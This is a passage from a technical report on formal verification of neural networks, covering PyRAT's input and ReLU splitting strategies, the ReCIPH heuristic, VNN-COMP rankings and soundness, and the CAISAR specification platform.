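Abstract interpretation is poorly suited to finding faults because, on its own, it can return "false" only if every input in the box breaks the property, and most faults affect a small part of the box. PyRAT therefore tries concrete inputs before it starts the analysis. Some are random points, and others come from adversarial attacks, which use the network's gradient to move an input step by step towards a violation. PyRAT runs each candidate through the original network, so a counterexample doesn't depend on any approximation. Users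 can tune this search or switch it off.

Without such a search, refuting a property by splitting the input set can be very slow. Serge Durand worked on PyRAT as a doctoral student at CEA List and Inria, the French computer science institute. His *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (2025) leaves the violated ACAS Xu properties out of its main comparison because most of them took much longer than the true ones.

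### Splitting the inputs

Branch and bound means splitting a problem that one analysis leaves open and analysing each part. PyRAT can apply it to the input set as follows:

1. Put the whole input box on a list.
2. Take a box off the list and analyse it.
3. If the property is false there, stop and return "false". The counterexample also lies in the original box.
4. If the answer is unknown, choose one input, cut its range into $k$ equal parts, and put the $k$ new boxes on the list.
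5. If the list is empty, return "true".

The earlier example $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 0.3s$, with $s = x_1 + x_2$ and both inputs between -1 and 1, shows why smaller boxes help. A plain zonotope gives $w$ a lower bound of -0.4 instead of 0. Halving both input ranges splits the box into four squares. On the two squares where the inputs have the same sign, $s$ doesn't change sign, so the zonotope is exact and gives 0. The other two squares contain part of the line $s = 0$, where the ReLU bends, and the zonotope gives -0.2 on each. If PyRAT halves the ranges of those squares again, the worst bound becomes -0.1, and another round of halving brings it to -0.05.

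So PyRAT can prove in a few rounds that $w$ never falls below -0.05, but no amount of splitting will prove that $w$ is never negative, because some square always contains the bend. Durand describes input splitting as asymptotically complete, meaning that with enough pieces the computed set can come as close as one likes to the true one. This holds only if a smaller box always gives a smaller computed set. The DeepPoly domain, which PyRAT also offers, does not always meet that condition, though Durand found that repeated splitting still tightens its bounds in practice.

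### Which input to cut

The number of pieces depends heavily on which input PyRAT cuts. Durand gives an invented example in which one input ranges over $[-2, 2]$ and the other over $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Starting with the wider input takes three cuts and seven analyses, while starting with the narrower one takes only one cut and three analyses.

The usual rule is to cut the widest input. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) presents it as the obvious choice, and the verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) still uses it. The rule takes almost no computation, but it ignores the network, so it repeatedly cuts a wide input that hardly affects the output.

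PyRAT uses a rule called ReCIPH (Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic), which Durand and his colleagues presented at a workshop in 2022. An analysis with a domain such as DeepPoly ends with two linear functions of the inputs, one that never exceeds the output and one that the output never exceeds. Let $\underline{\lambda}_i$ and $\overline{\lambda}_i$ be the coefficients of input $x_i$ in these two functions, and let $[l_i, u_i]$ be its range. The score of the input is

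$$\rho(x_i) = (u_i - l_i)\cdot\frac{|\underline{\lambda}_i + \overline{\lambda}_i|}{2}$$

and PyRAT cuts the input with the highest score. An input with a range of 4 and an average coefficient of 0.1 scores 0.4. One with a range of 1 and an average coefficient of 2 scores 2, so PyRAT cuts the second although it is narrower. The coefficients are a by-product of the analysis, so the rule needs almost no extra computation.

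If a property requires several outputs to satisfy a condition at once, PyRAT averages the scores over those outputs. If only one of several outputs has to satisfy its condition, PyRAT uses the scores for the output closest to doing so. Both choices assume the property is true, and a user who suspects it is false can swap them.

Durand compared ReCIPH with the widest-input rule and with "gradient smear", an earlier method that scores inputs by bounds on the network's gradient. The table gives the total number of analyses needed to prove each property with the DeepPoly domain.

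| ACAS Xu property | Networks | Widest input | Gradient smear | ReCIPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 68,467 | 16,521 | 15,289 |
| 3 | 42 | 319,306 | 209,924 | 16,140 |
| 4 | 42 | 25,906 | 2,206 | 1,828 |
| 5 | 1 | 142,637 | 29,169 | 7,023 |
| 9 | 1 | 3,055 | 3,877 | 2,395 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,331 | 217 | 335 |

ReCIPH needs fewer analyses than the widest-input rule on every property, by a factor that ranges from 1.3 on property 9 to 20 on property 5. Gradient smear is better than ReCIPH on property 10 and close to it on properties 1 and 4, but it needs an extra backward pass through the network before each cut. On one network, those passes took 39 of the 51 seconds spent on property 4.

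With ReCIPH, PyRAT proved property 1 on all 45 networks in 112 seconds. Reluplex had needed about 110 hours for 41 of them. Faster computers must explain part of this 3,500-fold speedup, but hardly all of it.

*ReCIPH* (2022) claims in its abstract that its method cuts the number of subproblems by a factor of up to 10 to 100. The ACAS Xu figures support the lower end of that claim, and the higher end comes from an industrial network described below. The idea has also spread beyond PyRAT. According to Durand, α,β-CROWN, a rival verifier developed mainly at American universities, has included a similar rule since September 2022. The developers of Libra, which checks networks for unfair treatment of people, replaced random choice with ReCIPH. With the same settings, the share of the input space Libra could analyse rose from 49% to 94%. One of those developers, Caterina Urban, also co-supervised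 Durand's thesis, so this was not a fully independent test.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, allow cuts along any plane through the input space, not just cuts on one input at a time. In the example above, a single cut along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ would separate the two modes of the ReLU completely.

### Why this fails on images, and splitting ReLUs instead

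If all inputs influence the output equally, halving the range of one of ACAS Xu's five inputs removes a tenth of the spread that they cause together. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of one removes about one part in 6,000. Halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and $2^{3072}$ for the image, a number with 925 digits. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* likewise notes that perception networks have so many inputs that narrowing just one rarely forces a ReLU into a single mode.

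Whether input splitting works depends much more on the number of inputs than on the size of the network. Durand gives the example of a set of networks from the 2024 verification competition that generate an image from five numbers and then estimate a distance from that image. The largest has 68 million parameters, but PyRAT solved every problem in the set by splitting the five inputs. There is no sharp limit on the number of inputs, since PyRAT also relied on input splitting for two sets with several hundred. Presumably many of those problems needed few cuts.

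For images, PyRAT splits ReLUs instead, as Reluplex did. It picks an unstable ReLU and analyses the network twice, fixing the ReLU in a different mode each time, so neither analysis needs a strip or triangle around that ReLU. If either analysis is inconclusive, PyRAT splits another ReLU.

In the example, one such split is enough. Where $s \le 0$, $w = -0.3s$, and where $s \ge 0$, $w = 0.7s$. Neither can be negative, so three analyses, counting the first inconclusive one, prove the property that input splitting could not. PyRAT has to keep the condition on $s$ in each case. Without the condition $s \le 0$, $s$ could rise to 2 and $-0.3s$ could fall to $-0.6$. A plain zonotope cannot store the condition, but a constrained zonotope adds it to its list of inequalities. The condition also restricts $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, so a single ReLU split can narrow many inputs at once.

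ReLU splitting makes PyRAT complete for ReLU networks. After enough splits, every ReLU has a fixed mode on each piece, so the network is linear there and PyRAT's domains represent it exactly. With unlimited time, the answer is "true" or "false". But in practice, the number of pieces can double with every unstable ReLU. PyRAT also approaches the best bound on each piece by gradient ascent and rounds pessimistically, so a property that holds with no margin could remain undecided. This completeness argument doesn't apply to sigmoids, which have no linear pieces.

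The choice of ReLU matters as much as the choice of input. The weight $\alpha$ of an unstable ReLU's noise symbol in the output indicates how much of the final uncertainty comes from that ReLU. PyRAT multiplies this weight by the effect of fixing the ReLU:

$$\gamma = (\delta_+ + \delta_-) \times \alpha$$

Here $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ measure how much forcing the ReLU into its positive or negative mode, respectively, affects that ReLU. Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that the score leaves out two effects. Fixing one ReLU may also fix others in later layers, and the new inequality may tighten the bounds on other ReLUs anywhere in the network. Reluplex's runs on ACAS Xu suggest that the first effect can be large.

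### What the experiments found

Lemesle and colleagues, who develop PyRAT, compared these methods on four sets of problems, using an Intel i9-11950H processor, an NVIDIA RTX A3000 graphics card and a single thread. They compared versions of PyRAT with each other, not with other verifiers. Three of the four sets come from the competition, whose organisers make small random changes to the properties each time, so the numbers differ slightly from the official results. The 2024 competition provides some outside confirmation for two of the sets. PyRAT solved every LinearizeNN problem there, and on ACAS Xu it proved 98.5% of the true properties and refuted all the false ones.

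The fourth set came from industry. Mooring lines hold floating offshore platforms in place, and operators need to know when one breaks. Kang, Tcherniguin and colleagues (2021) explain in *An AI-Based Detection System for Mooring Line Failure* that the usual sensors on the mooring equipment can fail and are costly to replace. They describe a neural network that instead uses only the platform's position, measured by satellite. The energy engineering company Technip Energies asked CEA List for help in showing that such networks were safe to use. CEA's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022) lists the concerns as whether a network does its job correctly, copes with imprecise sensor data and resists cyberattacks.

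The mooring-line network is tiny, with 7 inputs, 5 outputs and three hidden layers of 25 units. Its four properties cover large ranges of inputs, which leaves between 60% and 100% of the ReLUs unstable. Durand says the properties are under a non-disclosure agreement and resemble those for ACAS Xu. Readers can therefore compare proof times, but they can't judge how much the proofs imply for a real platform.

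The table gives the number of properties proved and refuted by each method, with the total time in seconds.

| Method | Mooring line (4 properties) | LinearizeNN (60) | ACAS Xu (186) | CIFAR-100 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, one pass | 0 + 0 (0.13 s) | 3 + 0 (12 s) | 4 + 13 (27 s) | 0 + 12 (100 s) |
| Constrained zonotopes, one pass | 0 + 0 (0.19 s) | 10 + 0 (52 s) | 42 + 13 (137 s) | 8 + 12 (262 s) |
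| Zonotopes, input splitting | 4 + 0 (95 s) | 58 + 2 (123 s) | 133 + 45 (3,377 s) | not reported |
| Constrained zonotopes, input splitting | 4 + 0 (140 s) | 58 + 2 (192 s) | 138 + 47 (2,921 s) | 8 + 12 (8,216 s) |
| Constrained zonotopes, ReLU splitting | 4 + 0 (95 s) | 19 + 0 (2,521 s) | 83 + 42 (11,022 s) | 32 + 12 (6,277 s) |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 + 0 (6.28 s) | 11 + 0 (3,182 s) | 22 + 14 (18,184 s) | timeout on all |

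For the mooring lines, hybrid zonotopes were about 15 times as fast as the best splitting methods. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, did the search, which involved at most 75 two-way choices, one for each ReLU. The proofs depend on the accuracy of Gurobi's arithmetic.

The three splitting methods show a trade-off between the time each analysis takes and the number of analyses needed. Over the four properties, input splitting took 14,124 analyses with plain zonotopes and 4,576 with constrained zonotopes, while ReLU splitting took 2,300. But a constrained zonotope analysis took about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.006 for a plain one. With input splitting, constrained zonotopes were therefore slower overall, because they needed a third as many analyses but each took five times as long. ReLU splitting halved the number of analyses again, so it took about as long as input splitting with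 plain zonotopes.

Durand ran the same network with the widest-input rule, which needed 3 to 7 times as many zonotope analyses as ReCIPH. The gap was much wider on a version with sigmoids in place of ReLUs. One true property took 1,613 analyses with the widest-input rule and 23 with ReCIPH, and another took 147 and 5. Two properties of that version were false, and even ReCIPH needed 1,855 and 175,137 analyses for them. A direct search for counterexamples is useful for such properties.

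Input splitting clearly performed best on both LinearizeNN and ACAS Xu. The LinearizeNN networks, which imitate a controller, have 4 inputs and up to 500 unstable ReLUs. PyRAT had 60 seconds for each property, and input splitting settled all 60 properties. The ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, and the limit was 116 seconds. The best version of input splitting proved 138 properties, refuted 47 and left one open.

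Cutting one of four or five inputs shrinks the whole box substantially, so many ReLUs become stable at once. Each new problem then has fewer noise symbols, takes less computation to analyse and gives more precise results. ReLU splitting fixes one ReLU directly and may fix others, but it adds an inequality that makes the next analysis slower. With hundreds of unstable ReLUs to choose from, ReLU splitting ran out of time on 61 of the ACAS Xu properties and 41 of the LinearizeNN ones.

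Hybrid zonotopes did even worse, because the solver's problem became too large. On ACAS Xu they left 150 properties undecided. At 116 seconds each, those timeouts would account for about 17,400 of the 18,184 seconds.

PyRAT was faster with plain zonotopes on LinearizeNN, but on ACAS Xu it was faster with constrained zonotopes and settled seven more properties. Lemesle and colleagues attribute this to the ACAS Xu properties taking longer to prove, so that the extra precision avoids enough analyses to make up for the added computation.

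The number of refutations also rose with splitting, from 13 to as many as 47 on ACAS Xu. PyRAT searches each smaller box for counterexamples, and if a box lies entirely within the faulty region, the analysis itself can return "false". Many of the 47 are probably violations of property 2, which Katz and colleagues had found to fail on 35 of 36 networks.

**CIFAR-100.** The last set concerns an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters, convolutional layers and residual connections. It sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs into 100 classes. The 100 properties require local robustness around 100 images, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Adversarial attacks refuted 12 of them before any analysis began, and later steps refuted no more. Plain zonotopes proved none and constrained zonotopes proved 8. Input splitting then used 8,216 seconds, close to the full time limit on each of the 80 open properties,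 without proving any more. ReLU splitting raised the total to 32 and left 56 open. For those 56 images, the experiment did not settle whether a small change could alter the answer. PyRAT ran these analyses on the GPU, so the 32 proofs also lack its guarantee against rounding errors.

Lemesle and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the speed of each analysis and the choice of which ReLUs to split. With 100 seconds per image, PyRAT has time for only a limited number of splits, and many can be wasted if the score used to choose them leaves out their indirect effects.

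## How does PyRAT compare with verifiers from university labs?

VNN-COMP, which has run every year since 2020, compares PyRAT with other verifiers, most of them from university labs. PyRAT finished second or third in each edition from 2023 to 2025, always behind α,β-CROWN.

### How the competition works

A problem in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. Competing teams, other university groups and companies propose the benchmarks. The time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, so the 186 ACAS Xu problems have a limit of 116 seconds each, which comes to just under six hours. Teams fix their settings before the organisers publish the final problems, but they can use different settings for each benchmark.

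The organisers run every verifier on rented cloud machines of equal price. From 2023 to 2025, PyRAT's team chose a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, while α,β-CROWN's team chose one with 32 virtual CPUs and a GPU. The points for each problem are:

- 10 for a correct proof or a correct counterexample
- 0 for "unknown", a timeout or a crash
- -150 for a wrong answer.

Verifiers earn no extra points for answering faster within the time limit. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample that one of them supplied and check whether it violates the property. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

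The organisers then convert the points into a score for each benchmark, with 100 for the best verifier, and add up the scores. Every benchmark has the same weight, however many problems it contains. In 2025, PyRAT proved four fewer properties than α,β-CROWN on cersyve, a benchmark of 12 problems about safety certificates for controllers, which lowered its score by 33.3. On safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, it proved 102 fewer, which lowered its score by only 9.4.

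### Results from 2023 to 2025

According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), PyRAT came third of seven, and its team entered eight benchmarks. Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, came second. From 2024 on, PyRAT's team entered every benchmark.

PyRAT is second in the main version of the 2024 ranking, and Lemesle and colleagues cite that place as a sign of its performance. But NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, had written its counterexamples in a slightly wrong format, and the scoring program treated them as wrong answers. An appendix to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) corrects this, which moves NeuralSAT from last place to second and PyRAT to third. PyRAT's official place is accurate, but the corrected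 ranking is a better guide to how the verifiers compare, and it matches the order in 2025.

| Verifier | Main developer | 2023 place | 2024 score, official | 2024 score, corrected | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 1 | 1200.0 | 1200.0 | 1566.9 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 4 | 0 | 1113.1 | 1430.2 |
| PyRAT | CEA List | 3 | 1000.8 | 1000.8 | 1228.4 |
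| CORA | Technical University of Munich | – | 251.7 | 439.5 | 987.2 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 6 | 530.0 | 530.0 | 796.4 |
| Marabou | Stanford, Hebrew University | 2 | 751.0 | 751.0 | – |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 5 | 572.5 | 572.5 | 740.3 |
| Highest possible | | | 1200 | 1200 | 1600 |

These scores cover the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half the teams voted for. The other benchmarks form an extended track, where PyRAT came second in 2024 with 398.5 points, against 900 for α,β-CROWN.

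Besides entering the competition, CEA List paid for its computing in 2024 and shared the cost with the software company MathWorks in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues do not name it among those who proposed benchmarks for 2025. The α,β-CROWN team proposed four of that year's 16 regular benchmarks, one of them with a group at Northeastern University, and these four account for about 243 points of the 338-point gap between it and PyRAT. Teams naturally propose problems related to their own research, but this is weak evidence of bias because the other teams voted on the list. For the two image benchmarks among the four, the α,β-CROWN team also removed problems that the basic version of its own method could solve.

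### Where PyRAT loses and where it keeps up

PyRAT finds nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but clearly fewer proofs. In 2025 it refuted 1,018 properties and proved 1,074, while α,β-CROWN refuted 1,082 and proved 1,493. In 2024 PyRAT solved 525 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, and proofs accounted for 422 of the difference.

The table shows the number of problems that each verifier solved on the 2025 benchmarks, ordered by the size of the gap.

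| Benchmark | Subject | Inputs | Problems | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | database and video-streaming software | 1–308 | 194 | 40 | 194 |
| safeNLP | sentence classification | 30 | 1,080 | 978 | 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet | image classification | 9,408 | 200 | 103 | 175 |
| SoundnessBench | test of verifiers | 12,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 3,072 | 200 | 86 | 129 |
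| SAT ReLU | test of verifiers | 2–100 | 100 | 59 | 100 |
| MalBeWare | malware classification | 4,000 | 150 | 139 | 150 |
| CORA | image classification | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 148 | 153 |
| cersyve | safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 185 | 186 |
| Dist-shift | distorted images of digits | 792 | 72 | 71 | 72 |
| cGAN | image generation | 5 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
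| LinearizeNN | aircraft taxiing | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Collins RUL | remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| TLL Verify Bench | specially structured networks | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| MetaRoom | moving camera | 5,376 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Large inputs explain only part of the gap between the two verifiers. PyRAT can't usefully split the inputs of an image network, but the image benchmarks CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet account for only 115 of the 483 problems in the 2025 gap. In 2024, two-thirds of the missing proofs came from NN4Sys and safeNLP, whose networks have at most 308 inputs.

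The safeNLP networks are small, with 128 ReLUs in one hidden layer, but their 30 inputs make it hard to verify them by splitting the input ranges. Halving every range once produces about a billion boxes, and the time limit is only 20 seconds. PyRAT improved on safeNLP, from 863 problems solved in 2024 to 978 in 2025, but fell from 53 to 40 on NN4Sys. Some NN4Sys properties combine many pairs of input and output ranges, so one problem may need many separate analyses, and the largest network has 37 million parameters. Either could explain the result, but Kaulen and colleagues don't analyse the cause.

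The SAT ReLU benchmark is built from 3-SAT puzzles, which were used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, and turned each into a network with a single hidden layer, for which a counterexample exists only if the puzzle has a solution. PyRAT found a counterexample for all 50 solvable puzzles, but proved that none exists for only 9 of the 50 unsolvable ones. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA gave the correct answer for all 100. These networks were designed to be hard to verify, so the result probably matters little for an aircraft function.

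PyRAT solved all 100 MetaRoom problems, which shows that a large number of inputs need not be an obstacle. The networks classify objects seen by a camera that moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Each image has 5,376 input values, but the set to analyse is so small that presumably few ReLUs are unstable.

Three of the benchmarks concern aviation: ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN and Collins RUL. The last, from Collins Aerospace, tests whether estimates of a component's remaining life respond sensibly to changes in sensor readings. PyRAT solved 307 of the 308 problems in these three benchmarks. The ranking therefore exaggerates the difference between the two verifiers for functions with few inputs, or few inputs that vary.

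The scoring also doesn't reflect differences in speed. In the 2024 timings by Brix and colleagues, nnenum took between 1.3 and 3.4 seconds on each of the first 45 ACAS Xu problems and PyRAT took between 5 and 56 seconds, but both verifiers got full points. Nnenum's team consisted of one student and his supervisor.

### What α,β-CROWN does differently

PyRAT pushes a set forward through the network. α,β-CROWN starts from the quantity in the property and works backwards, replacing each unstable ReLU with a straight line below or above its graph. Any line through the origin with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph, so the verifier is free to choose $a$. For the earlier example $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 0.3s$, with $s$ between -2 and 2, this gives

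$$w \ge a s - 0.3 s = (a - 0.3)\,s \ge -2\,|a - 0.3|$$

With $a = 0.5$, the slope that a zonotope uses, the bound is -0.4, the same as the plain zonotope's. With $a = 0.3$, the bound is 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. The α in its name refers to these slopes, and the β refers to further parameters that account for the conditions added by ReLU splits.

PyRAT's constrained zonotopes reach the same bound in this example by choosing multipliers, so a single α,β-CROWN analysis isn't necessarily more precise. α,β-CROWN probably does better on large networks because it can run more analyses, bounding many subproblems at once on a GPU. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers are converging on this combination of linear bounds, GPUs and branch and bound. Running PyRAT without a GPU kept its guarantee against rounding errors but must have limited the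 number of ReLU splits it could try on an image. The PyRAT team's switch to a machine with a GPU in 2026 fits this explanation.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also reuse what they learn while splitting. When α,β-CROWN has proved the property for one combination of ReLU modes, it can derive an extra inequality that rules out similar combinations elsewhere. NeuralSAT borrows the same idea from programs that solve logic puzzles. It records which choices of mode led to a contradiction and skips every later branch that repeats them. The description that PyRAT's team submitted in 2025 mentions nothing comparable.

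### Hidden counterexamples

The rules penalise a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample, and on difficult problems nobody does. *SoundnessBench* (2024) proposes building networks with counterexamples that the problem setters know but that are hard for anyone else to find.

The counterexamples must be hard to find, because most verifiers try an adversarial attack first, and if it succeeds they never reach the part of the program that produces proofs. The method chooses some points in advance and trains the network to give wrong answers there and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else. An attack that follows the gradient then has little to guide it towards the planted points. The benchmark has 26 networks of several types, with 206 planted counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof on a problem with a planted counterexample has a bug.

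The 2025 competition included a version with 50 problems, all of them false according to the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it. The outcome shows how little the official ranking says about soundness:

| Verifier | Counterexamples found | Proofs reported | Official score | Score with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 84 | 0 |
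| CORA | 0 | 18 | 36 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The official rules accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly when the organisers ran it on their own machine. Rounding differs between machines, so a counterexample that was valid on a team's computer could fail this check by a tiny margin. Under the exact check, NeuralSAT and CORA received 10 points for each of their 30 reported proofs. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, they counted all 30 as wrong. PyRAT gave no verdict on any of the 50 problems, and its official score was lower than what CORA received for 18 proofs of false properties.

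PyRAT's lack of wrong answers is only weak evidence that it is sound, since a verifier can avoid errors by not answering. α,β-CROWN's perfect result isn't independent evidence, because its own team set the problems. Ladner and colleagues kept the benchmark in 2026 and added a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. PyRAT's results on SAT ReLU, whose answers were also known in advance, are better evidence that it is sound, because all 59 of its verdicts were correct.

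PyRAT had no wrong answers in the regular track in 2024, and none in 2025 under the official rules. It had two in 2025, both on MetaRoom, if we count counterexamples that break the property only when a tiny error is allowed. PyRAT reported proofs for 97 of the 100 MetaRoom problems, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each found five counterexamples, so at least two problems received contradictory answers. The published results don't show whether PyRAT has a bug or its proofs are right and the counterexamples come from rounding. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample no longer counts against a proof if its output breaks the property only within the tolerance.

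### What a ranking is worth for a certified product

An engineer who uses a proof as evidence of safety cares more about false proofs than missing ones. The scoring is meant to reflect this, because one wrong answer cancels 15 right ones, but the score for a benchmark cannot fall below zero. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, tests many sample points and reports the property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. With the tolerance, the organisers counted 437 wrong answers from SobolBox in 2025, and it still scored 529 points out of 1,600.

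False proofs can also lower the scores of sound verifiers. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29, so the two contradicted each other on at least 19. The exact check penalised none of these proofs. NNV's result therefore counted as 100 points, and PyRAT's 86 answers earned 45.3. With the tolerance, NNV's score fell to 0 and PyRAT's rose to 66.7. NNV's team had added a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

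The competition's mix of problems differs from what an aircraft manufacturer would need. Six of the 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, with 1,832 of the 2,699 problems, ask for local robustness or a close variant of it. A high score on these is little evidence of how well a verifier would handle properties like those of ACAS Xu, which describe what the system should do. Teams also have months to tune their verifiers for known benchmarks, and the final problems differ only in small details. PyRAT's team selects its domains and splitting methods in this way. NeuralSAT's team says its verifier needs no tuning, so its results may be a better guide to how it would perform on a new network.

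The ranking does not take into account soundness in floating-point arithmetic, which PyRAT can guarantee only on a CPU. α,β-CROWN is described as computing in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, with no claim of floating-point soundness. An engineer preparing a certification file might reasonably prefer PyRAT's slower CPU mode to a verifier that solves more problems. However, PyRAT is closed source, so outsiders cannot check its code for mistakes.

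Kaulen and colleagues mention a longer-term goal that would make the choice of verifier less important. Verifiers would output each proof in a form that can be examined, as they already do with counterexamples. A small separate program could then check the proof, and an engineer would need to trust only that program.

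## What does CAISAR let an engineer ask of a network?

CAISAR, CEA List's open-source platform, lets an engineer working on an aircraft function write requirements in a richer language than VNN-LIB, using terms such as feet and advisories. It then generates the VNN-LIB files that verifiers take as input.

### What VNN-LIB leaves out

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, reduce a VNN-LIB property to one pattern. If every input lies between two constants, then every output lies between two constants, and one chosen output is no greater than certain others. The inputs and outputs of a single network are the only variables. Several ordinary requirements do not fit this pattern:

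- a computation on an input, such as the conversion of feet into the scaled values that the network expects
- a comparison of two networks, such as "the compressed network's output stays within 0.125 of the original's"
- a chain of networks, where one network's output is another's input and the engineer cares only about the final result
- a comparison of two runs of one network.

ACAS Xu has a requirement of the last kind, because the mirror image of an encounter should produce the mirror image of the advisory. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this symmetry on all 45 networks with AIMOS, a testing tool developed alongside the platform. On average, the answers matched in 89.7% of cases when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and in 95.3% to 99.8% for the other four. The test covered only sample inputs, and VNN-LIB at the time could not express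 the symmetry for a verifier to prove.

CAISAR's design and its published experiments date from before VNN-LIB 2.0, which lifted the restriction to one network.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), by eleven researchers including Guy Katz of Reluplex and two from CEA, lists further faults in VNN-LIB. The format can only express that a violating input exists, so anyone who wants to prove a statement about all inputs has to negate it by hand. A mistake in the negation produces a valid file that specifies the wrong property. Local robustness takes one line of mathematics, but for a network with 792 inputs and 10 classes it takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, which hardly anyone will proofread. A property also cannot refer to a dataset, although local robustness is usually a claim about every image in one.

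Cordeiro and colleagues also object that VNN-LIB has no formal definition of what its statements mean, so nobody can prove that a program reads or writes it correctly. ONNX has the same weakness. Its documentation explains convolution, the central operation of image networks, in a single sentence with no formula.

### The embedding gap

Property 1 of ACAS Xu caps the score for clear of conflict at 1500 when the intruder is at least 55947.691 feet away and much slower. The network never receives a distance in feet. The surrounding software first subtracts a mean from each input and divides by a range, because networks train better on values of similar size. Afterwards it converts each score back. For the clear-of-conflict score $o$, the conversion is roughly

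$$\text{score} = 373.94992\, o + 7.518884$$

The benchmark's property files are written in the network's own units, so the cap of 1500 becomes

$$\frac{1500 - 7.518884}{373.94992} \approx 3.991$$

Neither the ONNX file nor the VNN-LIB file records that 3.991 stands for 1500. If an engineer converts values using constants from a different version of the network, the verifier may well return a valid proof, but for the wrong set of encounters.

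Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. They write the whole system as $s(u \circ f \circ e)$. Here $f$ is the network, $e$ turns real-world quantities into the vectors that the network accepts, $u$ turns its output back into something meaningful, and $s$ is the program around them. A verifier can prove a property $\Xi$ of $f$ alone. Two more steps lead from there to a claim about the system:

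1. If a network satisfies $\Xi$, then the network together with its conversions satisfies a property $\Phi$, which uses real-world quantities.
2. If that combination satisfies $\Phi$, then the whole program satisfies the property $\Psi$ that people actually want.

For property 1, $\Xi$ is the inequality with 3.991 and $\Phi$ is the version in feet and original scores. $\Psi$ would be a statement about the aircraft, such as that it never comes too close to the intruder. The embedding gap exists because $\Xi$ is about vectors of numbers, while $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are about things in the world.

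Discrete inputs cause more trouble than a change of units. If an input encodes "yes" or "no" as 1 or 0, a property that allows only those two values needs an "or". This slows verification, and the slowdown grows quickly with the number of possible values. People therefore usually write $0 \le x \le 1$, which also allows meaningless values such as 0.97, so the property may fail at a point that can never occur. The ACAS Xu networks avoid this problem for the previous advisory because each of its five values has its own set of networks.

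### From a requirement to a verdict

CAISAR extends Why3, a mature platform for proving that ordinary programs meet their specifications. The user writes a program and its specification in WhyML. Why3 then generates the logical statements that must be true for the program to be correct, and passes them to automatic or interactive provers. Researchers have used Why3 on robot navigation algorithms and quantum programs. WhyML is strongly typed, so Why3 rejects a specification that confuses, for example, a class label with a measurement.

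CAISAR adds to WhyML types for models, vectors and datasets, a function that loads a model from a file, and an operator, written `@@`, that applies a model to a vector. Specifications treat a network as an ordinary mathematical function.

In this language, property 1 becomes a short program with a contract. The contract requires five valid inputs that describe a distant, slow intruder, in feet and feet per second. The program normalises the inputs, applies the network, picks the clear-of-conflict score and converts it back. The contract then promises a result of at most 1500. An aviation engineer who has never used a verifier could check most of this against the original requirement. From there, CAISAR proceeds as follows:

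1. It interprets the built-in functions. It loads the models and datasets, computes whatever it can compute in advance, and replaces a statement about a vector with statements about its elements. A claim about every image in a dataset becomes one claim per image.
2. It converts each model into its neural intermediate representation, a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU. The format covers a subset of ONNX.
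3. It looks for parts of the specification that VNN-LIB cannot express and moves them into the graph.
4. It rewrites what is left for the chosen verifier. Marabou, for example, searches for violations, so CAISAR negates the property automatically.
5. It runs the verifiers and collects their answers in one report.

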